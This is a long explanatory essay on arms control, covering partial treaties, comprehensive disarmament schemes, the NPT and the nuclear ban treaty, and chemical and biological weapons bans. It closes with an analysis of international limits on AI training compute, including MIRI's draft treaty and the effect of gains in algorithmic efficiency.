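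A later attempt to replicate the finding mostly failed. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (2023) reports no effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a check that they had taken in the information, support for regulation fell by less than two points on a 100-point scale, and the difference was only marginally significant. A related experiment on neonicotinoids, a group of insecticides, may explain why such effects are small. Participants who read about voluntary action by companies were more likely to think that the problem was already being solved, a belief associated with less support for regulation. But the same information also changed their beliefs in a way associated with more support, which worked against the first change.

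David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein found a clearer effect in *Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax* (2019). Their partial measure was a nudge that enrolled households in green energy unless they opted out. Over six experiments, one with people involved in policymaking, offering the nudge reduced support for a carbon tax. They think the nudge gave people false hope of solving the problem cheaply. When they told participants how little the nudge would achieve, support for the tax no longer fell, and participants still supported the nudge.

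These results transfer poorly to treaties. A carbon tax would cost respondents money, so a painless alternative appeals to them mainly because it avoids that cost, rather than because it makes them complacent. Voters can also get a tax or regulation from their own government, whereas a stronger treaty needs a rival's consent, and a first treaty may show that the rival will give it. An arms treaty is also already legally binding, unlike a company's voluntary promise. The condition about near-universal participation might still apply, since a treaty between the only two superpowers covers most of the world's nuclear weapons.

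The experiments also measure opinions, which may be the wrong thing to measure. Americans' beliefs about nuclear war changed very little in the four decades after Hiroshima, but how urgent the subject seemed did change, and activism rose, collapsed and rose again. A survey about nuclear weapons makes people think about them for a few minutes, so it cannot detect that the public has stopped thinking about them, and a null result would not refute Boyer.

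### When a first step adds to the demand

The evidence for complacency is fairly strong for American activists in 1963 and 1964, some of whom gave the treaty as a reason for moving on. It is weak for defence budgets. Complacency among the wider public is plausible but unmeasured, and the effect would have to be large to matter. In the earlier example of a treaty that removes 100 weapons and a possible successor that removes 600, signing the first does net harm only if it lowers the chance of the second by more than about 17 percentage points. Two points on an attitude scale can't be compared directly with a change in probability, but nothing in the experiments suggests an effect that large.

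Some partial measures have sustained public demand for stronger ones. Either side could end the 1958 test moratorium at any time, so people still had something to lose. Late in 1959, 77 per cent of Americans wanted it to continue, and the campaign for a treaty was still growing. The 1963 treaty, by contrast, was permanent and had removed the fallout. SALT I removed nothing that ordinary people could see, and the movement that followed asked for much more. A first step therefore seems most likely to satisfy people when it permanently ends the visible part of a danger, and least likely to when it is provisional and its supporters admit how little it does.

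A first step can also create pressure inside governments. Bunn argues in *Arms Control's Enduring Worth* (1990) that each side can justify further cuts at home by pointing to what the other has already given up. He expected Soviet leaders to find deeper unilateral cuts politically difficult until the West accepted negotiated ones. This kind of pressure can work without public protest, but only if some officials want the next agreement.

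Bunn also points out that of the reciprocal gestures Washington and Moscow exchanged in 1963 and 1964, only the restraint written into the test ban treaty survived. Campaigners who reject a modest treaty in the hope of a stronger one have to keep their movement strong until governments offer that stronger treaty, and neither SANE nor the Freeze managed this.

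## Is comprehensive disarmament a workable alternative?

Campaigners who find partial treaties too weak can point to several schemes for comprehensive disarmament, some of which governments drafted. These schemes also had stages, but they had an agreed end point and usually a timetable, whereas the parties to an incremental agreement can stop after any step.

### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet reply

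Bernard Baruch, a financier representing the United States at the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed the first such scheme for atomic weapons on 14 June 1946. In the speech that became known as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he asked governments to hand the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry to an international authority. The authority would run every plant capable of making bomb material, control supplies of uranium and thorium, and license safer work such as small research reactors. The ban on government-run plants would also simplify inspection, because inspectors who found one would not have to work out what it was for.

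Baruch estimated that a country starting from nothing would need several years to build a bomb, but that a country that seized a plant run by the international authority might need only twelve months, or less if it had prepared in secret. He therefore wanted swift punishment for violations, which no great power could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and give up its existing ones only once the controls were working. The plan would take effect in stages, but Baruch set no dates for them.

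The Soviet Union replied five days later by proposing the opposite order. Its draft treaty, reprinted in the Soviet collection *The USSR Proposes Disarmament* (Potyarkin and Kortunov, 1986), required every party to destroy its atomic weapons within three months of the treaty's taking effect, but provided for no inspectors. A year later Moscow proposed an international commission that would inspect nuclear plants periodically and investigate suspected violations. The commission could only recommend punishment to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

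The order mattered because only the United States had any bombs, about nine of them in mid-1946. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and given up its own bomb project while the Americans were still armed. Under the Soviet plan, the Americans would have disarmed before anyone could check whether others were building a bomb. On 30 December 1946, the UN commission adopted its report based on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The plan got no further because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council.

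Better terms might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Potyarkin and Kortunov say Moscow rejected it because it would have put Soviet nuclear production under American control and exposed military secrets. But Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement possible or even desirable. Removing the veto would also have achieved less than Baruch hoped, since punishing a superpower would have meant going to war with it.

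### Disarming by timetable

In September 1961 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on eight principles for general and complete disarmament, the McCloy-Zorin principles, named after their negotiators. Zorin and Stevenson's *Joint Statement of Agreed Principles for Disarmament Negotiations* (1961) called for states to disarm in stages with time limits, with no state gaining an advantage at any stage, and for inspectors to have unrestricted access without a veto. Dean Rusk, the American secretary of state, was more cautious in private, stressing that this was "not a disarmament agreement or plan", according to a note to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Mission to the United Nations*.

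The principles left out a sentence the Americans wanted that would have let inspectors check the weapons each side kept as well as those it destroyed. Suppose a country declares 1,000 missiles and destroys 300 while inspectors watch. If the inspectors cannot look for others, they do not know whether 700 remain or 1,000. Soviet officials replied that inspecting the remaining forces before disarmament was complete would be espionage.

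Both governments presented detailed drafts in Geneva the following spring. The American one comes from the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Blueprint for the Peace Race* (1962).

| | American outline, April 1962 | Soviet draft, as amended by September 1962 |
|---|---|---|
| Time allowed | Two stages of 3 years, then a final stage of no set length | 5 years in all |
| Troops after stage one | 2.1 million each | 1.9 million each |
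| Conventional weapons left after stage two | 35% | 35% |
| Nuclear missiles and bombers left after stage one | 70% | A small number of missiles |
| Foreign military bases | Cuts begin in stage two | All closed in stage one |

The drafts were similar on troops and conventional weapons but differed widely on nuclear forces. According to the United Nations record, a Bulgarian delegate argued in Geneva that only the Soviet draft would remove the nuclear danger in the first stage. The Soviet draft would also have closed the American bases in Europe and removed almost all the missiles and bombers that protected Western Europe, while most of the Soviet army remained nearby. The American outline would have brought inspectors into the Soviet Union while the United States kept 70 per cent of its bombers and missiles.

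The Americans tried to make inspection less threatening by suggesting that each country might divide its territory into zones, with inspectors entering more of them as disarmament went on. If a country had ten zones and inspectors chose three at random in the first stage, they would have a 30 per cent chance of choosing the one that contained a secret depot, while the country would expose only three tenths of its territory. This was an early attempt to solve the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, which is that inspections capable of detecting cheating can also help an attacker.

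The timetables were less fixed than they looked. The second stage of the American plan could begin only after every militarily significant state had joined. That would have included China, which had no seat at the Geneva talks, and France, which had refused to take its seat. A government that wanted to stop could therefore have done so between stages, much as it could between two incremental treaties. A strict timetable has a different weakness. Everyone knows which cut is the last, and in the model of shrinking steps, that gives both sides a reason to cheat.

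In September 1962 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, offered to let both superpowers keep a few intercontinental missiles until the end of the second stage of disarmament. In 1965 the Soviet Union extended this to the end of the third stage. Even the Soviet government, which publicly favoured rapid and total disarmament, had accepted that the United States would want some insurance against hidden weapons.

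### Ten hidden warheads

Coe and Vaynman argue that a limit of zero needs more monitoring than a limit of 100. Suppose two rivals agree to equal limits and one secretly keeps ten extra warheads. Under a limit of 100, it has 110 warheads against its rival's 100, but under a limit of zero, it has ten and its rival has none.

| Warheads allowed on each side | The cheat's total | The cheat's advantage |
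|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 1,510 | 0.7% |
| 100 | 110 | 10% |
| 10 | 20 | 100% |
| 0 | 10 | The other side cannot retaliate |

Ten hidden warheads would hardly matter if each side had 1,500, but they might decide a war if every other warhead had been destroyed, unless the victim could rearm in time. The accuracy of inspections depends partly on past records. The American government's accounts of its plutonium up to 2009 show a gap of about 2.4 tonnes, out of roughly 112 tonnes made or acquired. Most of the gap probably reflects poor measurements and material lost in waste. But 2.4 tonnes would be enough for 600 bombs at 4 kilograms each, and inspectors could not prove that none of it had been hidden.

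Smaller programmes are easier to check. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then compared its production records with the uranium it still had and found no sign that any was missing. This is the clearest case of a country giving up bombs it had built itself. However, South Africa faced no nuclear-armed rival, and its government wanted the inspectors to succeed.

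Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, argued that hidden warheads were only part of the problem, because governments that destroyed every bomb would still have the scientists, designs and industry to build more. He compared them to Switzerland, which does not really have an army but could have one tomorrow if it decided to today. In his view, the useful question about any country is how many weapons it could make, and how soon.

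Schelling then imagined a serious crisis between two disarmed powers. Each must assume the other will start building bombs, so both start. The first to finish might bomb the other's laboratories and demand surrender while its own stockpile grows. A responsible government would foresee this and keep some plutonium hidden, perhaps at the bottom of a well, where radiation detectors could not find it. Schelling concluded that this "would be a nervous world", in which the former nuclear powers kept rebuilding plans on high alert and had already chosen their targets.

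Schelling supported deep cuts and objected only to eliminating the last weapons. He accepted that rivals might negotiate a rapid "rearmament agreement" that gave each a small deterrent under the inspection system already in place. But his case against zero rested partly on conditions in 2009, when he saw no arms race coming among the existing nuclear powers and did not want to replace that quiet with a nervous peace. Since then China has greatly enlarged its arsenal and New START has expired, so keeping some nuclear weapons now looks less comfortable than it did.

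### The abolitionists' replies

Advocates of abolition answer that a few bombs do not give a country the power Schelling supposed. *Freezer Burn, Part II* (Bollfrass, 2009) argues that destroying cities has seldom won wars, which end when armies face defeat. Bollfrass also thinks only the United States and Russia could hide enough material to stay close to a bomb. These two would have disarmed only after settling their main disputes, and all the major powers would have agreed on a swift conventional response to cheating.

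The point about war aims is weak, because a government that could lose several cities might give way even if its army were intact. The point about politics is stronger. Schelling assumes that the weapons disappear and nothing else changes, but governments that still expected to fight each other would never have gone below a hundred warheads. Hiding material would also be harder than his image of the well suggests. A government would have to guard its plutonium and keep engineers in practice, and inspectors could look for the guards and engineers. Even so, the point about politics shows only that relations would be good at the time of disarmament, and they might sour twenty years later.

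Sagan (2009), in *Shared responsibilities for nuclear disarmament*, accepts that former nuclear powers could rearm and thinks this could help to keep the peace, since a country that starts to rebuild will expect its rivals to follow. Whether it does depends on how long rebuilding takes and how soon it is noticed. If one country needs four weeks to build a bomb and its rival needs six, and the rival takes a week to notice, the first has a bomb three weeks before the second. If both need six months and inspectors notice within a week, the first country's lead is at most a week, and other governments have months to intervene.

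Sagan would lengthen those times by putting uranium enrichment and plutonium separation under international control, including in countries that have never had a bomb. He would also have suppliers require a country that leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty to close its imported plants and return the technology. This revives part of Baruch's plan, and many non-nuclear states object, because the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy.

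Sagan also expects enforcement to improve. Without nuclear arsenals, leaders could no longer tell themselves that deterrence would restrain a new nuclear state, so they would take even a small violation seriously. They would have a stronger motive to act, but also more to fear, because they could not threaten nuclear retaliation against a violator that already had its first bomb.

Michael Quinlan, a former head of Britain's defence ministry, doubted that weaponless deterrence would work, because it would require foresight from every government. Sagan replied that a world of many nuclear arsenals requires at least as much foresight, and that mistakes there do far more harm. If the present system has a 0.5 per cent chance of nuclear war each year, the chance over a century is about 39 per cent. If disarmed powers faced a grave crisis once in fifty years, and one crisis in four ended with someone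 building and using a bomb, the annual chance would also be 0.5 per cent, but the war might involve ten bombs instead of thousands.

The figures are invented, and abolition is the better option only if it does not make other wars much more common. The Second World War killed more than 60 million people, nearly all without nuclear weapons. Schelling worried most about wars like that one, which began when no nuclear weapons existed and ended with their use.

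### Five recognised owners

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which divides its members into nuclear and non-nuclear states, is the best test of whether limiting weapons makes them respectable. It recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Under Article VI, every member promises "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race, on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty for general and complete disarmament.

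Indian officials have long called this division nuclear apartheid. Jaswant Singh, an adviser to India's prime minister, used the phrase in the title of a 1998 essay defending India's nuclear tests that year. Statements by officials of the five lend the charge some support. In 2007 Tony Blair told Parliament that the treaty made clear Britain's right to possess nuclear weapons, although the text only defines who counts as a nuclear-weapon state. Sagan quotes John Deutch, a former head of the CIA, who thought Washington was unwise to promise disarmament it had no intention of pursuing.

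The treaty's defenders argue in response that it restrains more than 180 countries, most of which have more to fear from a neighbour's bomb than from Britain's. Bandarra (2026) says in *No Consensus, Again* that the treaty has been central to preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but grants that disarmament has lagged. Fuhrmann and Lupu's comparison of members with similar non-members supports the claim that the treaty helps prevent their spread. Defenders also point out that the critics themselves rely on the treaty. In 1996 the International Court of Justice relied on Article VI of the treaty when it unanimously advised that governments must conclude disarmament negotiations as well as begin them.

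The 2026 review conference gave both sides some evidence. It ended on 22 May after four weeks in New York, and was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) attributes the final breakdown largely to one sentence, which said Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on the sentence. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw no consensus and did not put the text to a decision.

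The text had already lost much of its content. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), negotiators weakened or removed language on the urgency of disarmament, a successor to New START, no first use, the expansion of arsenals, and the principle that the treaty's indefinite extension does not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear states, which agreed on little else, worked together to remove commitments to specific action. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames these states' resistance, along with the Iran war.

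The five's opposition to a sentence denying their right to the weapons is hard to reconcile with the idea that they regard their status as a temporary trust. But they would have had no reason to oppose it if the treaty had settled that right. Most members still treat the right as disputed, and they also defeated an American attempt to delete support for the complete test ban. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, finds that support for the treaty is strong in words but weak in action. Members can thus complain and withhold approval for decades without getting the five to give up any weapons.

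### A ban without the owners

Frustration with Article VI led other governments to write the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which they adopted in July 2017 and which took effect in January 2021. Its members may not develop, test, make, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, host another country's, or help anyone else do so, as the United Nations' *States Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* explains. A nuclear state may join before disarming if it accepts a plan to destroy its weapons within ten years, the limit members have set. The treaty postpones the choice of inspectors until such a state applies.

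Its supporters do not expect that soon. They want to stigmatise the weapons, so that owning them brings shame instead of status. Melissa Parke, who heads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, complains that too many people have become resigned to them as permanent (The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Leads Global Push for Nuclear Disarmament in New York* (2025)). When the treaty's first review conference opened on 30 November 2026, she rejected the idea that anyone can manage nuclear arsenals responsibly (UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026)). This directly challenges Joseph Nye's 1986 case for tolerating careful owners.

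The treaty has 75 parties, and 26 more countries have signed but not ratified it. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. Parke nevertheless saw signs of influence in a new British inquiry into the treatment of nuclear test veterans and a wider French law on compensation for test victims. But a government can compensate the victims of old tests and still build new warheads. Stronger evidence of stigma would be a government cancelling a weapon, or having an ally's removed from its territory, because voters had come to think it shameful.

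NATO governments object that the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) ignores the threats that make them rely on deterrence and that it could weaken the NPT. Critics also argue that shaming governments works unevenly, because campaigners can lobby a parliament in London or Berlin but not the ruling party in Pyongyang, and that rivals would gain if only the democracies disarmed. Supporters reply that no state has disarmed because of the treaty, so it has not disarmed any state unfairly. VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference* reports that supporters at the conference again described the treaty as a complement to the NPT and the test ban.

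### Germs and gas

Governments have also banned two other kinds of weapon of mass destruction outright, chemical and biological weapons. Both bans grew out of the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibited the use of these weapons in war but let states keep them. RIAC contrasts the protocol, which governments mostly observed even in the Second World War, with a church council's ban on crossbows in 1139. That ban allowed the use of crossbows against Muslims, and Christian soldiers kept using them against each other for another 400 years.

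The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids states to develop, make or keep such weapons, but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and President Yeltsin admitted the cause only in 1992. Talks on adding inspections collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft.

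The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is much stricter. It has its own agency, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects chemical factories and watched governments destroy about 72,000 tonnes of declared agents. The United States finished last, in July 2023, eleven years after the extended deadline. Some members have cheated. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up 1,300 tonnes, but OPCW investigators later blamed its air force for further attacks with sarin and chlorine. Britain accused Russian agents of using a nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018.

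The two records suggest that inspection greatly improves compliance, and that a ban can be worth having even if a few members break it. Syria killed many people with its hidden stocks, but this did not endanger the other members' survival, and no major power rearmed in response. In a disarmed world, ten hidden nuclear warheads might well threaten other states' survival and lead major powers to rearm.

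Chemical and biological weapons were also easier to give up. Gas drifts with the wind, soldiers can wear masks, and germs may infect the side that spreads them. Above all, the strongest states had other weapons to rely on. When Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, his advisers argued that the United States did not need them because it had nuclear weapons, and that it would benefit if poorer countries had no cheap substitute for a nuclear arsenal. States that gave up nuclear weapons would have only conventional forces to fall back on, and some nuclear states have weak ones.

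### Bans and steps together

The ban on chemical weapons came in steps. Governments first prohibited their use. In the 1972 convention they banned biological weapons and promised to keep negotiating on chemical ones. In 1990 Washington and Moscow agreed to stop production and cut their stocks to 5,000 tonnes each, and the complete ban followed in 1993. The Dutch Interchurch Peace Council's fear that a limited agreement would become an excuse for inaction did not come true here, although the chemical ban came twenty-one years after the biological one and Iraq's use of gas in the 1980s helped bring it about.

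The McCloy-Zorin principles had proposed a similar relation for all weapons. The eighth principle called for early agreement on partial measures, provided that they did not prejudice the full programme and would form part of it. A 30 per cent cut with inspectors meets this condition, because any later plan would need both cuts and inspections. It rules out a ceiling that lets each side build a new generation of missiles, since a full programme would have to start by scrapping them.

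Comprehensive bans and incremental agreements conflict most over alliances. A country under American nuclear protection cannot join the 2017 ban treaty and keep that protection, but it can support a treaty that reduces the American and Russian arsenals. The two approaches conflict least over inspection. Before 2009, Britain and Norway had begun testing ways for a country without nuclear weapons to help check that another had dismantled a warhead, without learning how to make one. Sagan treats this work as preparation for abolition, but a successor to New START that counted stored warheads would need it just as much.

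## What does a limit on AI training compute restrict?

Arms control negotiators have usually limited what they could count. SALT I, for example, limited launchers instead of warheads. Restraining the race to build more powerful AI poses a similar problem, because the danger lies in what a model can do, and nobody can reliably predict that before training it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would rather limit capability directly, but in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* they propose limiting training compute as a substitute. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks AI much smarter than humans would probably cause human extinction.

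Compute is a convenient substitute because a developer can estimate before a training run how many operations it will take. A large run also needs thousands of specialised chips, which very few companies can make. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest circuits. The chips fill large buildings and use a lot of electricity. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find any site with more than about 10,000 of them.

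Frontier language models have also become much more capable as the compute used to train them has grown. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, estimates that this compute has increased about fivefold a year since 2020.

### From chips to FLOP

To find the total for a training run, multiply the number of chips by each chip's top speed, by the share of that speed the run achieves (its utilisation), and by the time in seconds. Nvidia's H100 chip, a common unit for these comparisons, can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If 30,000 of them run for 100 days at 40 per cent utilisation, the total is:

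30,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 1.03 × 10^26 FLOP

A developer could reach the same total training compute with 60,000 chips in 50 days, or with 3,000 chips in a little under three years. A limit on the total therefore does not restrict how many chips anyone owns.

What a limit restricts also depends on whether it counts only the final training run or experiments as well. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5. With experiments included, GPT-5's total would probably be higher than GPT-4.5's, because OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

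Developers usually keep their totals secret, so most published figures are estimates.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10^24 | Estimate cited by Scher and colleagues |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.6 × 10^25 | Epoch AI, inferred from test scores |
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | Below 10^26 | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.0 | About 3 × 10^26 | Outside guess |
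| Grok 4 | About 5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI's largest known run |

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed the figure for the 2026 Claude models on 4 December and said that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute the company uses, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. The guess for Fable comes from Vladimir Nesov's reply to backslashN in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong. Nesov had earlier put Anthropic's Opus 4 series at about 3 × 10^26 FLOPs, which now looks at least three times too high for some of those models. Someone with access to the data centre can easily count the compute used, but outsiders' estimates can be badly wrong.

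### A ban at 10^24

Scher and colleagues have written a complete draft treaty, which is the most detailed proposal for limiting training compute internationally. It sets these limits:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Training with more than 10^22 FLOP but below those limits | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
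| Training with less than 10^22 FLOP | Unrestricted |
| Owning a cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent | Allowed only at a declared, monitored site |

A developer in the monitored band would have to hand over its training code, its data and an estimate of the total compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the training run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list.

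The limit of 16 chips supports the limits on FLOP. An undeclared cluster of 16 H100s, running at 50 per cent utilisation and at a lower numerical precision that doubles their speed, would need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins, and two years to reach 10^24, where the ban begins. The draft also counts every operation in full, whatever its precision, so developers could not reduce their totals by using lower-precision arithmetic.

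The separate limit on further training applies to models that already exist. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models using more than 10^24 FLOP and published many of them for anyone to download. A treaty could not recall the downloaded copies, but it could stop companies from using large amounts of compute to improve them.

The proposed limit is strict. DeepSeek-V3 used three times as much training compute as it would allow, and Grok 4 about five hundred times as much. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty and START I as precedents for setting a limit below what the parties already have. The comparison is imperfect, because those treaties made governments scrap ships and missiles, whereas this limit would reduce the size of future training runs but let companies keep running every model they had already trained.

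The draft also restricts research on methods that would make general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, on ways of training across many scattered sites, and on better AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or robots for specific tasks, would stay legal. Officials could also exempt some larger training runs they judged safe.

The United States and China would govern the agreement through an Executive Council, which could admit other members later. The council would act only by consensus. A technical body under a director-general would handle inspections and propose changes to the limits. In an emergency the director-general could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

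Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement. They also accept a risk of breakout, since a country that kept its chips could leave it and start a large training run quickly. If governments destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need ten years or more to rebuild, but everyone would lose the benefits of running existing AI.

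### Thresholds that trigger duties

Existing laws use training compute to decide which rules apply. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, and its developer then has to evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, applies above 10^26 FLOP. Both laws allow developers to train models above these thresholds.

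If the threshold is set too low, a ban stops harmless work, while a duty creates unnecessary paperwork. A lawmaker can therefore reasonably set a lower threshold for a duty than for a ban. Yet the draft treaty's ban starts at a tenth of the European threshold for duties and a hundredth of the Californian one. The laws are meant to cover the few largest models on the market, whereas Scher and colleagues want a limit well below any model that might be dangerous.

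California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP already misses important models. McCandlish said that some of the Claude models trained with less compute than that had advanced the frontier, and that an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, had escaped regulation because of the threshold. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers, although it expects this change to bring in more of its own models than of most competitors'. McCandlish's disclosure also advertised Anthropic's efficiency, but a company trying only to avoid regulation probably wouldn't have asked for a lower threshold.

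### Effective compute

A capable model can fall below an old threshold because developers keep finding ways to get more out of each operation. Effective compute measures the combined result:

effective compute = training compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year

If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a training run of C operations (FLOP) after t years matches a run of C × g^t operations in the base year. With a threefold yearly gain, a run of 10^24 operations three years from now would match a run of 2.7 × 10^25 today.

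Estimates of g vary widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects several. One, based on 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023, found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, a gain of 2.7 times a year, with a plausible range of about 1.8 to 6.3. Another used the falling price of running models that reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, it put the gain at 3.2 times a year, with a range of 1.5 to 6.8. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2 to 6 times, while *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates of up to 60 times. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for pairs of models in which the newer one matched the older with less compute. The yearly gains ranged from 2 to 400 times, with a median of about 10, but the paper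 treats this method as quite unreliable.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What a 10^24 run is worth after three years | Years until it matches a 10^26 run today |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 × 10^24 | 6.6 |
| 3 times | 2.7 × 10^25 | 4.2 |
| 6 times | 2.2 × 10^26 | 2.6 |
| 10 times | 10^27 | 2.0 |

A fixed limit on training compute therefore lets capability keep rising under every estimate of algorithmic progress. SALT I's launcher freeze had the same weakness, because it let the superpowers keep adding warheads. But they took about twenty years to triple their warheads, while AI developers seem to triple what they get from each computing operation in about a year.

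The limit on unmonitored chips has the same problem. If 16 H100s is the right limit today and efficiency triples every year, the equivalent limit is about five chips next year, two the year after, and less than one the year after that. *The Closing Window* warns that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip could train a dangerous model. To prevent this, a government has to keep lowering the limit or slow the research that improves efficiency.

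The more AI progress depends on growth in compute, the more a fixed limit would slow it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies three yearly factors: 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for greater spending on hardware and 3 for better algorithms. Effective compute therefore grows about elevenfold a year. A fixed limit on FLOP would remove the first two factors and leave threefold growth, which cuts the growth rate by a little over half on a logarithmic scale.

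Other researchers disagree with that split in both directions. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes frontier advances mainly to compute, which grew almost 5,000-fold in its data, while efficiency gains shared across the industry were 7.5-fold. On those figures, a limit would remove about four-fifths of the growth. But the analysis leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and now lead the field. *My picture of the present in AI* offers a guess that algorithms account for 60 to 80 per cent of overall progress, in which case a limit on compute would remove at most 40 per cent. McCandlish's account of Anthropic's recent models fits the second estimate better.

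A cap might also slow efficiency gains. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that better methods made small models about 8 times more efficient, but estimated a gain of around 3,360 times for models of the size companies were training in 2023. Some of the measured progress therefore came from using new methods in larger runs, where they help more, and that part might stop if runs stopped growing. But most of the gain came from a single invention, the transformer architecture behind today's language models, and another like it could undermine a limit with little warning.

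A common limit on compute would also favour whichever country or company had the best methods. The "secret sauce" study found that some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. Rivals would therefore have a strong reason to steal the leader's methods.

The disclosure about Claude made some supporters of compute limits pessimistic. backslashN called it bad news for most proposed international agreements, because clusters too small to monitor might soon be able to train dangerous models. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient, a developer would still need 10^26 FLOP to match it. At the rate in the earlier example, 16 chips would take about two hundred years to do that.

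### What a training limit leaves free

Developers can also improve a trained model's results by letting it use more compute on each question. In a 2026 analysis, Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump in performance and have since improved two to three times as fast as other models. Over the same period, developers increased both the compute used to answer questions and the use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. MIRI's draft would count the reinforcement learning as training, but not the compute used to answer questions.

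In November 2026, OpenAI published scores for how well its models predict text after pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same despite being almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later training and reasoning. OpenAI wants developers to agree on limits based on this score instead of on compute. The score would capture efficiency gains that a FLOP count misses, but it too would leave out everything after pretraining. The Chinese article *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports that Anthropic published its own loss curve in December.

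Better training data is another way round the limit. The draft defines a training run as a process that adjusts a model's parameters, so a company could use any amount of compute to have an old model write training text for a new one, and only the new model's training would count towards the limit. If the run was in the monitored band, inspectors would see the text and could object to it, but they would have to judge its quality as well as count operations.

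The research behind new algorithms needs little compute at first. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers could have worked out about half of the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight H100s, or around 10^21 FLOP. The draft's monitoring starts at ten times that amount. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need bigger and more visible tests.

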